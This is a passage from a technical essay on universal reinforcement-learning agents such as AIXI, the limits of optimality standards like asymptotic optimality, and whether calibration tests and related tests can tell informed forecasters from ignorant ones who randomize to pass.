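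This test does exclude policies, but a policy passes exactly when it maximizes the weighted sum, which is how Hutter defined AIXI. How much passing means therefore depends entirely on whether the weights are sensible. The weights come from program lengths, which depend on the programming language or, formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine. This choice matters little for Solomonoff induction, because changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no similar guarantee.

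### A prior that makes AIXI obey

Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow a computable policy that gets only every third bit right, although guessing at random would get half right.

Let M be the original weighted mixture of environments. Let N be an environment that behaves like M while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from π. The new prior gives N a weight of 1/2 and M a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. Every computable environment still has some weight through M, so the new prior is universal.

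While AIXI follows π, N and M make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, AIXI remains about 99% sure that departing from π means no reward ever again. Departing is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, even if M would then give the maximum reward forever. AIXI therefore follows π as long as the value M predicts for doing so is above 0.01. It learns to predict the results of its own actions accurately but never learns what rewards the alternatives would have brought.

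When AIXI uses a prior like this, its intelligence score as measured by the original prior can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, every computable policy, including "do nothing", scores nearly the maximum under some universal prior. If the agent cares about only a fixed number of steps, every policy is uniquely optimal under some universal prior. In that case, being optimal for some universal prior is another test with a false-pass rate of 1.

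One could object that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their examples should count as unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. One could require that translating programs between the chosen machine and a standard one add few bits in either direction. With ε = 0.01, however, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends partly on the length of π, so a bad policy with a short program adds few. The requirement also doesn't specify which machine should be the standard. The result shows that a universal prior doesn't guarantee that AIXI will behave well, though it doesn't show that AIXI behaves badly under most priors.

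### Learning to act optimally

Leike's thesis considers eight standards of optimality and finds that only asymptotic optimality is both nontrivial and independent of the prior. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, had defined two versions of it. Both concern the gap, at each step, between the highest value that any policy could obtain from the agent's current position and the value the agent's own policy will obtain. The strong version requires this gap to shrink to zero in every computable environment, while the weak version requires only its average over time to do so. Quitter fails both, because in A its gap is 1 from the third step on.

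AIXI fails too, whatever its prior, as Laurent Orseau proved. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a simple example of why in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% prior chance that it gives 0 forever. At the start, trying the second action once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so a Bayesian agent stops trying the action and won't discover the change if its reward rises to 1 at step 1,000.

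Exploring on a fixed schedule is not enough for strong asymptotic optimality. Suppose up pays 1/2 and down pays 0. Choosing down three times in a row lowers the value at the start of that run to at most 0.36, so a strongly optimal policy can do this only finitely often. Now suppose the environment changes so that, after the policy's last such run, the third down in a row and every down after it pay 1. A policy that never again tries three in a row gets at most 0.5, while always choosing down is worth 0.81. Lattimore and Hutter used a similar argument to show that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.

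The argument can fail for a policy that randomizes. If the policy explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores less and less often but never stops. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used randomization to build Inq, an agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq meets the strong standard in every computable environment, as long as it does not become ever more farsighted. This disproved the claim, in Leike and Hutter's 2015 list of standards, that strong asymptotic optimality is impossible.

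Other agents also explore enough. A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that its expected gap shrinks to zero. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, introduced AIQI, which predicts its future reward directly without modeling the environment. For any chosen margin, a suitable version of AIQI eventually keeps the gap within that margin. The proof assumes that the predictors AIQI considers include the correct one, which depends on how AIQI behaves.

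Even weak asymptotic optimality rules out every deterministic policy that a program can compute. For any such policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses. Like the guarantees for logical inductors, asymptotic optimality puts no limit on mistakes before any particular time.

### The cost of trying everything

In environment B, Steady loses all future reward with its third action. From then on it counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from the same position. An agent can therefore be asymptotically optimal even if it ruins its prospects early, as long as it then does as well as it still can. For this reason, *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of universal agents, advises taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt".

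The standard even requires agents to risk destruction. For any computable plan, however reckless, some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but will give maximal reward forever if the agent tries the plan once more. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must allow for this possibility by trying the plan infinitely often. If each try has at least a 10% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 50 tries is at most about 0.5%. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, which they regard as incapacitation. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly maximal reward forever.

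One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a great enough height. He never tried it, so he was not asymptotically optimal. The paper calls AIXI's decision to stop exploring "reasonable behavior", which seems right. If good reasoners refuse such experiments, they fail the test, and passing it is evidence against a candidate. The problem again comes from giving contrived environments the same standing as plausible ones. Because of these environments, every policy passes the test of Pareto optimality, and any policy that leaves something untried fails the test of asymptotic optimality.

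Another standard, sublinear regret, compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy would have earned from the beginning. The shortfall must grow more slowly than time, so falling into a permanent trap counts as a failure. No policy can meet this standard in every environment, because the first action may trap the agent permanently and the agent can't know which action is safe. Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling meets it if the agent can always recover from its mistakes and the discounting satisfies some conditions. Assuming that recovery is always possible rules out permanent traps, though, and the standard was attractive because it penalized agents for falling into them.

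Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest guarantee. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The mentor need not be close to optimal, but Mentee is guaranteed only to match the mentor's performance, and its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

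## Calibration: a test that a forecaster can pass without knowledge

Every policy passes the test of Pareto optimality, so passing it is no evidence that an agent is good. Many people fail calibration tests, but a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be nearly sure of passing one by randomizing forecasts according to a plan. Theorists call such a test manipulable.

### Why calibration looks like a fair test

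A test is unfair if someone who knows the right answers is likely to fail it. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proved a theorem showing that calibration is not unfair in this way. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, learns whether it rained, and then makes the next forecast. A tester selects some of the days and compares the average forecast on them with the fraction that were rainy. He may use any selection rule, as long as he decides about each day before he knows its weather. For example, he could select every day with a forecast near 30%, or every day that follows a dry one.

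The theorem concerns a coherent forecaster, whose forecasts all come from one probability distribution over every possible sequence of weather. If the tester selects infinitely many days, then according to that distribution, the gap between the average forecast and the fraction of rainy days among those selected shrinks to zero with probability 1. If the distribution is the true one, the forecaster will pass in the long run with probability 1.

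Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a coherent forecaster always expects to be calibrated if she knows all the earlier outcomes, but that without this feedback she expects it only under further conditions. For example, if one coin toss settled the weather for a whole year, even the right forecasts could look badly calibrated without feedback. The same can happen with the runs of sentences that a single digit of pi decides.

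A forecaster can be coherent without being calibrated. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane gives the example of someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are coherent, but they will probably turn out to be wrong within days.

The theorem troubled Dawid because it makes every coherent forecaster certain of her own calibration. Suppose that each day she names a temperature that she thinks has an even chance of being exceeded, and over many days 80% of them are exceeded. Her distribution already specified what to forecast after any such record, so adjusting her next forecast would be incoherent, even though it seems obvious that she should. Kadane replied that her certainty concerns only the infinitely distant future, which no finite record can contradict. He also pointed out that nobody can work out in advance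 how they would respond to every possible discovery. This removes most of the conflict for real forecasters, since they can revise incomplete beliefs without contradicting anything they had settled.

### Passing without seeing the pattern

Suppose it rains every other day. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) compare a forecaster who sees the pattern and alternates between 100% and 0% with one who says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of the days with a forecast of 50%. But the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

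The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, both calculated by grouping the days by forecast. A calibration test measures only the calibration part, which is the average squared difference between each day's forecast and the frequency of rain in its group. The refinement part is the average variance of the weather within the groups, which is low if the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones.

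| Forecasts on wet and dry days | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Only the cautious forecaster in the last row fails a strict calibration test, although her Brier score is far better than that of the forecaster who always says 50%.

Dawid makes a similar point with a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain. If she doesn't know that frequency in advance, she can estimate it by forecasting (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. If the fraction of rainy days approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1, her forecasts approach the same limit and she is calibrated, whatever patterns she has missed.

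### No deterministic method always passes

If the weather has no stable frequency of rain, this rule can fail, and so can every other deterministic rule. Given any method that computes a single forecast from the past, suppose it rains exactly on the days when that forecast is below 50%. The frequency of rain is then 100% in every group of days with a forecast below 50% and 0% in every other group, so each forecast differs from the frequency in its group by at least 50 percentage points. Because the method is deterministic, one can work out this sequence of weather in advance, and nobody has to observe the forecasts to produce it.

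Dawid had doubted, without ruling it out, that a coherent distribution could stay calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) proved that none can.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, found a way around this by letting the forecaster randomize. Suppose she tosses a coin each day to choose between forecasts of 45% and 55%, and the day's weather cannot depend on the toss. If it rains on half of the days, it will rain after about half of her forecasts of each kind, so each is off by only 5 points. If it starts to rain more often, she can move to a higher pair of forecasts. Foster and Vohra proved that a randomized method can be calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of weather, with probability 1 over the forecaster's randomizing.

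In *Calibrated Forecasts*, the game theorist Hart (2022) recalls that journals repeatedly rejected the paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". The paper appeared in print seven years after the technical report.

### A proof that reverses the order of play

Hart's own proof, which dates from 1995, treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a rainmaker who chooses the weather. The first step is to make the game finite. Suppose it lasts 1,000 days and the forecaster may use only ten forecasts: 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. Her calibration error at the end is

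the sum over all forecasts d of (n(d)/T) × |r(d) − d|,

where T is the number of days, n(d) is the number of days on which she forecast d, and r(d) is the fraction of those days that were rainy. This is the average distance between her forecasts and the frequencies of rain.

Now suppose she knows the rainmaker's strategy. He may randomize, so she still doesn't know what the weather will be, but she can calculate the probability of rain each day from the strategy and everything that has happened so far. She then announces the nearest allowed forecast, which is at most 5 points away. Because the weather is partly random, the fraction of rainy days after each forecast will also differ somewhat from what she expected. If she uses each of the ten forecasts on about 100 days, the typical difference is at most 5 points, as it is for the fraction of heads in 100 coin tosses. Her expected calibration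 error is therefore at most 10 points.

That step was easy because she knew the strategy she was replying to. In the last step, she must choose her strategy first, and the rainmaker can study it before choosing his. Reversing the order in this way usually fails. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of every child. In a finite game where both players may randomize, however, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that she does no worse by choosing first. Since she has a reply to each of the rainmaker's strategies with an expected error of at most 10 points, she must also have a single random strategy that achieves this bound against all of them.

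Matching pennies shows why randomizing is essential. Two players each show a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player always loses if her opponent knows her choice in advance. But if she tosses her coin, she wins half the time on average, even if her opponent knows she will toss it.

In general, N allowed forecasts and N³ days are enough for an expected error of at most 1/N. With 100 allowed forecasts, an expected error of at most 1 percentage point is therefore guaranteed after a million days, or about 2,700 years. Hart shows that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and rounds them in the same way can need a number of days of the same order, so ignorance does not explain why it takes so long.

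The rainmaker in this theorem knows the forecaster's strategy and remembers all past weather and forecasts. His only restriction is that he must choose each day's weather without seeing that day's forecast. If he could see it, he could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%, and randomizing would not help the forecaster. The theorem's guarantee covers only her average calibration error, so a forecast she rarely uses may be far off, and she could still have a Brier score of 0.25 on weather as predictable as rain on alternate days.

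The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists but doesn't construct one. Other proofs of the theorem do give explicit methods.

### Stricter tests with the same weakness

A tester can catch the forecaster who always says 50% by selecting the days that follow a dry one, since it rains on all of them. Dawid's theorem shows that this is fair, because someone who knew the true probabilities would still pass. But an ignorant forecaster can pass even when the tester checks many selections of days. Researchers soon extended Foster and Vohra's result to such tests, as Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) recount in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*. In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni proved that the problem is not limited to calibration.

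Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a general version with two conditions:

1. Whatever process produces the outcomes, a forecaster who announces its true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. A decision to fail a forecaster depends only on the outcomes so far and on her predictions up to that point, and not on what she would predict later.

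If a test meets both conditions, then for any δ > 0 there is a random way of choosing forecasts that passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every possible sequence of outcomes. If informed forecasters pass a test 95% of the time, for example, ignorant forecasters can use such a strategy to pass with probability 94.9%. Their false-pass rate is then 0.949, so a pass multiplies the odds that someone is informed by only 0.95/0.949, or about 1.001.

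The proof again reverses the order of play. Anyone who knew the process could pass by announcing its probabilities, so a single random strategy should pass whatever the process is. But the minimax theorem doesn't automatically apply to a game that goes on forever, so Olszewski and Sandroni require every failure to come at some finite date.

Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, lets the tester wait for the whole infinite record. The tester sees only each day's forecast and outcome, and the rule for passing must be a Borel function, a technical condition that the usual statistical tests satisfy. The axiom of choice implies that a non-Borel test exists that nobody can manipulate, but this is of little practical use. Neither theorem includes the other, because Olszewski and Sandroni's tester may also consider what the forecaster would have predicted after outcomes that did not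 occur.

The first condition is necessary for the result, since nobody can fool a tester who fails everyone. It is also demanding, because it covers every possible process. Olszewski and Sandroni defend this by arguing that one can hardly show that inflation, for example, follows any of the well-known simple processes. And if a tester knew that the outcomes were independent draws with a fixed probability, he could estimate it from the data without an expert. The second condition holds automatically when the forecaster gives only one forecast at a time. The theorem does not cover some tests that require a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history.

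### What a pass reveals about the forecaster

On one reading, these theorems show that tests of this kind cannot identify knowledge. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, give the example of a client who pays an expert $1 for forecasts and charges a $10 penalty if the expert fails a test that informed experts fail 1% of the time. An informed expert expects to gain 90 cents. An ignorant expert who can pass with probability 98.9% expects to gain 89 cents, so both accept the contract and will almost certainly pass. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, restate the problem more generally. If an expert cannot gather more information before reporting, every charlatan would also accept any contract that every informed expert would accept.

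Calibration is worthless as a test of forecasters who know the test and are willing to game it, but it can still be useful for others. Dawid cites evidence that experienced weather forecasters are well calibrated on the whole, and they presumably don't achieve this by following a random strategy designed to pass. The false-pass rate depends on the population the forecasters are drawn from, as it does with candidates built to pass other tests.

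Olszewski and Sandroni also note that planned forecasts need to match the true probabilities only in the properties that the test checks. A tester who keeps the test secret could therefore check a property that the forecaster did not plan for. But secrecy gives little protection if the forecaster can guess a short list of tests that he might use, because she can plan for all of them at once.

Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, show how. They represent a test as a gambler, Sceptic, who starts with $1, bets at the forecaster's odds and must never go into debt. The forecaster fails if Sceptic becomes infinitely rich. Some strategies exploit poor calibration, and others exploit subtler faults, such as errors that average out more slowly than they would if the forecasts were true probabilities. To combine several tests, Sceptic divides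 the dollar among their strategies. If any strategy wins an infinite amount, Sceptic becomes infinitely rich, so a forecaster who prevents this passes all the tests. Vovk and Shafer use the minimax theorem to prove that a forecaster who randomizes can prevent it whatever the outcomes are.

In practice, the list cannot be too long. If Sceptic gives a strategy a thousandth of the dollar and loses the rest, that strategy must multiply its money by 100,000 to turn the original dollar into $100. With a long list, it therefore takes much more evidence for a forecaster to fail any one test.

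### Forecasting well without a model

On a more hopeful reading, the same theorems show that good forecasting is possible without a model of the process. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) turns this idea into a practical method. Its forecaster doesn't need to randomize, because Sceptic's bets must vary continuously with the forecast.

Before each forecast, Sceptic announces a continuous function S(p), the number of tickets he will buy if the forecast is p, with negative numbers meaning sales. Each ticket costs p dollars and pays $1 if it rains, so his gain is S(p)(y − p), where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster then chooses p much as the logical induction algorithm sets a price against a single trader. She announces a p at which Sceptic makes no bet. If there is none, continuity implies that he buys at every p or sells at every p. She then announces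 100% if he always buys and 0% if he always sells, so he cannot gain.

This is consistent with the result that every deterministic method can fail. Suppose it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The defensive forecasts then approach 50%, but they are not strictly calibrated, because it always rains after those just below 50% and never after the others. A continuous test cannot detect this fault because it treats 49.999% and 50% almost identically, and a person who reads the forecasts to a limited number of decimal places cannot detect it either.

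In one version of the method, the forecaster adds up her past errors for each possible forecast p, giving the most weight to days when her forecast was close to p. She then looks for a p at which the total is zero. Vovk and colleagues tried this on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, the forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the frequency of ones so far. When the zeros began, the forecasts fell fairly quickly, even though the overall frequency of ones was still about 25% after all 1,000 zeros. When the ones began, the forecasts rose again but slowed around 50%.

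The tests can also use other information, such as the previous day's weather. Suppose it rains on alternate days and one test checks the days that follow a dry one. The forecaster can no longer pass by always saying 50%, because her forecasts for those days must average close to 100% in the long run. So someone who starts out ignorant can learn to forecast well if the tests cover the patterns that matter. Vovk and colleagues call calibration "necessary but far from sufficient" for good forecasts, since a calibrated forecaster can ignore useful information.

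Forecasts that pass a calibration test can be useful even if the forecaster has no special insight. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that a forecaster can choose a set of quantities, such as the losses from various decisions, and make forecasts for which the average of each quantity is close to what it would be if outcomes were drawn at random with the forecast probabilities. Foster and Vohra proved that if players in a repeated game use calibrated forecasts, their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a recommended action and cannot expect to gain by departing from it while the others follow theirs.

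How useful a necessary-condition test is depends on how demanding it is. Perdomo and Recht begin with a very weak test, which requires only that the average forecast match the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster can say 0% on the first day, and from then on say 100% after a rainy day and 0% after a dry one. After T days, her forecasts add up to the number of rainy days in the first T − 1 days, so their average differs from the frequency of rain by at most 1/T. If it rains on alternate days, starting with the first, she passes this test even though she is completely wrong every day and her Brier score is 1, the worst possible.

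Vovk and Shafer suggest calling such forecasts "descriptions of the past" instead of predictions, because the forecaster succeeds whatever happens. I think that name fairly describes what the theorems guarantee. As Perdomo and Recht emphasize, whether her next forecast is good depends instead on whether the future resembles the past.

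## Tests of forecasters that resist ignorance or reward honesty

A forecaster who knows nothing about the process generating the data can still manipulate nearly any test that informed forecasters would pass whatever the process, if the test considers only the forecasts actually made. Theorists have proposed several repairs, each of which gives up some of these properties. Calibration measures also often let a forecaster who knows the true probabilities improve her score by misreporting them.

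### Asking for the whole theory in advance

A tester can require the forecaster to provide a complete theory before the first day, giving a probability of rain after every possible history. For 30 days, the theory must include more than a billion forecasts, though a short formula may generate them all. The tester can then take into account what the theory would have predicted if the weather had been different.

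Dekel and Feinberg showed in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (2005) that such a test can be impossible to manipulate. An informed forecaster who announces the truth passes with probability 1. An ignorant one is certain to fail on uncountably many sequences of weather, however she randomizes. The proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a claim about infinite sets that cannot be proved or refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that, as a result, the outcome of the test is sometimes unknowable. If the theory is that each day's weather is a fair coin toss, and it then stays dry on every third day and rains on all the others, nobody can work out whether the theory passes.

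Their own test has explicit formulas and doesn't need the continuum hypothesis. It starts from a list of sequences s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on that includes a continuation of every finite history, such as a list of all sequences in which the rain eventually stops for good. For each whole number k, the tester defines a neighborhood of each sᵢ as all sequences that match sᵢ for the first t days. She chooses the smallest t for which the theory gives a probability of at most 2^(−k−i) to matching sᵢ for t days and departing from it later. The theory fails if the actual weather is not on the list but falls, for every k, into at least one of the neighborhoods defined for that k.

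If the theory is a fair coin, each further day of agreement halves the probability, so t = k + i. A match for k = 10 means that the weather agrees with s₁ for 11 days, s₂ for 12 days, or s₃ for 13 days, and so on. These probabilities add up to at most 2^(−10). The theory fails only if there is a match for every k, so if the coin really is fair, it fails with probability zero. By the same bound, any true theory fails with probability zero.

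The neighborhoods are small, but any history has some continuation that leads into one. Olszewski and Sandroni use this to prove that, for any random way of choosing a theory, the forecaster is certain to fail on all sequences outside a "first-category" set. A first-category set is a union of nowhere dense sets that can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. A set is nowhere dense if any finite history can be extended by some number of days so that no sequence starting that way belongs to the set.

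Such sets are small only in a topological sense and can still have high probability. The fair-coin theory passes only on a first-category set of sequences, yet a fair coin produces a sequence in that set with probability one. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an ignorant forecaster will probably fail. Suppose she believes that the process is one of a thousand candidates but doesn't know which. She can announce their average as her theory. If the average were true, it would fail with probability zero. Each candidate makes up a thousandth of the average, so the probability of failure is also zero under whichever candidate is true. Olszewski and Sandroni note that every test that informed forecasters are nearly sure to pass has a similar weakness, and they don't claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail theirs.

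Their test removes her guarantee of passing on every sequence. Under the contract with a $1 fee and a $10 penalty, her worst case is now a loss of $9, so she will decline if she judges the contract by its worst case. If she is less pessimistic, she may still accept. A variant of the test can reject a theory after finitely many days, but it has a small chance of rejecting a true one.

### Comparing forecasters with each other

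Calibration tests become much harder to game when a second forecaster is present. The cross-calibration test in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) groups days by the combination of forecasts. For example, Ann might say 40% on half of 1,000 days and 20% on the rest, while Bob always says 30%.

| Ann | Bob | Days | Rainy days | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 500 | 200 | 40% |
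| 20% | 30% | 500 | 100 | 20% |

Tested alone, Bob is perfectly calibrated, because it rained on 300 of his 1,000 days. In the cross-calibration test he is off by 10 points in both rows, and Ann is right in both. (The forecasters in the actual test announce narrow ranges, and the frequency must end up within the range for every combination that keeps recurring.)

An informed forecaster passes with probability 1 whatever the others do. An ignorant forecaster can pass alongside her only if the two announce the same or neighboring ranges on all but finitely many days, so he must end up close to the truth. Feinberg and Stewart prove that, for any strategy he uses, he fails with probability 1 unless the true process belongs to a first-category set.

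Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, explain why a second forecaster makes such a difference. Suppose a coin toss each day sets the chance of rain at 90% or 10%. To someone who doesn't see the tosses, this is the same as a 50% chance every day, so a tester with only one forecaster has no grounds for failing the one who says 50%. But if another forecaster sees the tosses, her forecasts show how much the first is missing.

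This protection depends on an informed forecaster being present. Feinberg and Stewart also have a stricter version for cases where nobody is informed, in which the frequency may not lie on the boundary of a range. Two ignorant forecasters then have no chance of both passing, except on a small set of weather sequences. However, the stricter test fails some informed forecasters, such as one whose true probability lies exactly on a boundary.

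Al-Najjar and Weinstein's own test compares how much probability each forecaster gave to what actually happened. For any desired precision, it identifies the informed expert within a fixed finite time, unless the other's forecasts are close to hers. In an example from Kavaler and Smorodinsky, a fair coin decides whether it rains, one forecaster always gives rain a 60% chance, and the other always gives it 10%. The first forecaster gives rain 6 times the probability that the second does, and gives dry weather about 0.44 times (0.4/0.9). After five rainy and five dry days, multiplying these ratios gives about 135 to 1. Their version of the test converts this into 99.3% confidence that the first forecaster is the better one. This tells someone who must follow one of them which to prefer, although both are wrong.

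Comparing two forecasters does not always reveal which one is informed. If they disagree only on the first day, their likelihood ratio never changes after that. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) therefore allows an inconclusive verdict. With that option, its test has zero probability of naming the wrong forecaster when one of the two has the correct model.

### Restricting the processes or the forecaster

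An ignorant forecaster's best defense is to announce an average, so the tester benefits from knowing that the truth is not an average. Suppose an event has a chance of either 25% or 75%. A forecaster who knows which can always name an outcome with only a 25% chance of occurring, while one who considers the two equally likely cannot do better than 50%. Whitmeyer and Zhang say two earlier repairs create a "hole" of this kind in the set of theories or probabilities that the tester must allow for. But an informed forecaster loses her protection if the true process lies in the hole.

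Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, restrict the test to processes that, like the standard ones in statistics, can be learned from data. The expert must name a date by which he will know enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. For example, 10,000 tosses of a coin are usually enough to find its bias to within a percentage point. An informed expert passes, and an ignorant one cannot manipulate the test because he has no basis for choosing the date. Whatever date he names, some learnable process takes longer to learn.

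Another option is to let some informed forecasters fail. In Stewart's *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (2009), a tester with her own prior uses a likelihood test that separates informed from uninformed experts with high probability under that prior. The test also rejects informed experts when the tester quickly learns the true probabilities herself, but this happens only for a topologically small set of processes. Rejecting them is reasonable if she wants to know whether an expert can add to what she would learn anyway. Feinberg and Lambert's *Mostly Calibrated* (2011) obtains a similar result with a test based on calibration.

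The manipulation theorems also place no limit on the forecaster's computing power. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra designed a test that uses only the forecasts made along the way but takes a great deal of computation to manipulate, so it protects the tester only against forecasters who cannot compute that much.

### A contract for experts who can learn

An expert may start out knowing no more than anyone else but be better at finding things out. Whitmeyer and Zhang cite evidence from geopolitical forecasting tournaments, where people who revised their forecasts more often looked at more information and became more accurate over time. How often they revised was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts.

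In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, a client offers a contract to someone who is either an expert or a charlatan. Either type may be unsure which of several models governs the outcome. After accepting, an expert can pay for an experiment before reporting, but a charlatan cannot. A contract "screens" charlatans if experts are willing to accept it whatever their initial beliefs, while charlatans strictly prefer to decline it under at least some initial beliefs. Such a contract is possible only because experts can learn from the experiment.

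In the contract that works, the client pays a fee, the forecaster names the outcome he considers least likely, and he pays a penalty if it occurs. Suppose there are two possible outcomes and two models, each of which gives a different outcome a 75% chance. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the correct model 75% of the time. The fee is $45, the penalty is $100 and the study costs $5.

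A charlatan who considers the models equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so he expects to lose $5 and declines. An expert with the same beliefs runs the study and names the outcome that the study suggests is less likely. That outcome occurs with probability 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%, so he expects to gain $45 − $37.50 − $5 = $2.50. His expected gain is the same whatever his initial beliefs, so every expert accepts.

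Many charlatans accept the contract too. One who is 80% sure of a model gives the less likely outcome a 35% chance, so he expects to gain $10. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to experts fails to deter charlatans with certain beliefs. A charlatan may be just as confident as an expert who has finished the study, and a contract that attracts that expert will then attract him too.

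The client must also know the most that learning could cost and the least it could help. If the study cost $10, an expert who considered the models equally likely would decline this contract too. A larger penalty and fee could make the study worthwhile again, but no fixed contract works for every possible cost. The general result also assumes that the forecaster cares only about expected money, so it could fail if the forecaster fears a large penalty.

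### Scoring better by misreporting

These repairs are meant to catch forecasters who know too little. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, ask what a forecaster should do if she knows the true probabilities and wants the lowest possible penalty. Let OPT be the lowest expected penalty that any forecasting strategy can achieve for a given distribution of outcomes. A measure is (α, β)-truthful if, for every distribution, the expected penalty for honest forecasts is at most

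α × OPT + β.

A perfectly truthful measure is (1, 0)-truthful, so no misreport can lower the expected penalty. A measure that always gives zero also satisfies this definition but is useless. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore require completeness, meaning roughly that the average daily penalty shrinks to zero for correct forecasts, and soundness, meaning that it does not shrink to zero for systematically wrong ones.

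The most familiar measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between each forecast and how often it rained on the days given that forecast. Haghtalab and colleagues show how a forecaster can game it, using an example where weather comes in blocks of three days. A fair coin decides whether it rains on the first day, the second is always dry and the third is always rainy, so the honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 blocks, it might have rained on 54 of the 100 days with a forecast of 50%. Those forecasts are off by 4 points and cover a third of the days, so the honest forecaster's calibration error is about 1.3 points.

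A strategic forecaster also starts each block with 50%. If it rains on the first day, she says 50% again on the second, although she knows it will be dry. If the first day is dry, she says 0% on the second day and 50% on the third, although she knows it will rain on the third. Every block now has exactly one rainy day and one dry day with a forecast of 50%, and her other forecasts are all correct, so her calibration error is zero.

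| Forecaster | Calibration error after 54 wet first days | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.3 points | 0.083 |
| Strategic | 0 | 0.167 |

The strategic forecaster doubled her Brier score by hiding what she knew on a third of the days. The Brier score is perfectly truthful but not complete, since correct forecasts of a fair coin score 0.25 no matter how many flips there are.

This weakness extends beyond contrived weather. Haghtalab and colleagues also study smooth calibration error, the largest weighted sum of daily errors possible when the weights must change gradually with the forecast. If each day's weather is independent and its chance of rain stays away from 0 and 1, the honest forecaster's smooth calibration error over T days grows at least in proportion to √T, while a strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of log T.

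Their remedy is to toss a coin for each day to decide whether it counts, and average the smooth calibration error over all possible results of the tosses. The strategic forecaster can no longer rely on canceling an error, because the day with the error may count when the day meant to cancel it doesn't. In the three-day example, her advantage disappears because each block adds an error of +1/2 or −1/2 with probability 1/4 each, and otherwise zero, whether she is honest or strategic. In general, honest forecasts have an expected penalty within a constant factor of the lowest possible one, though misreporting can still bring a gain within that factor. The measure is also complete and sound.

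### How closely a measure can reward honesty

A calibration measure can be perfectly truthful if the forecaster must make all her forecasts before seeing any outcomes. Ordinary calibration error is far from truthful even in this setting. Suppose patients have different risks of a disease, all between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest doctor gives each patient a different probability, so each forecast is compared with a single outcome and is off by at least 1/3. A doctor who tells everyone 50% can have an error close to zero if the average risk is 50%.

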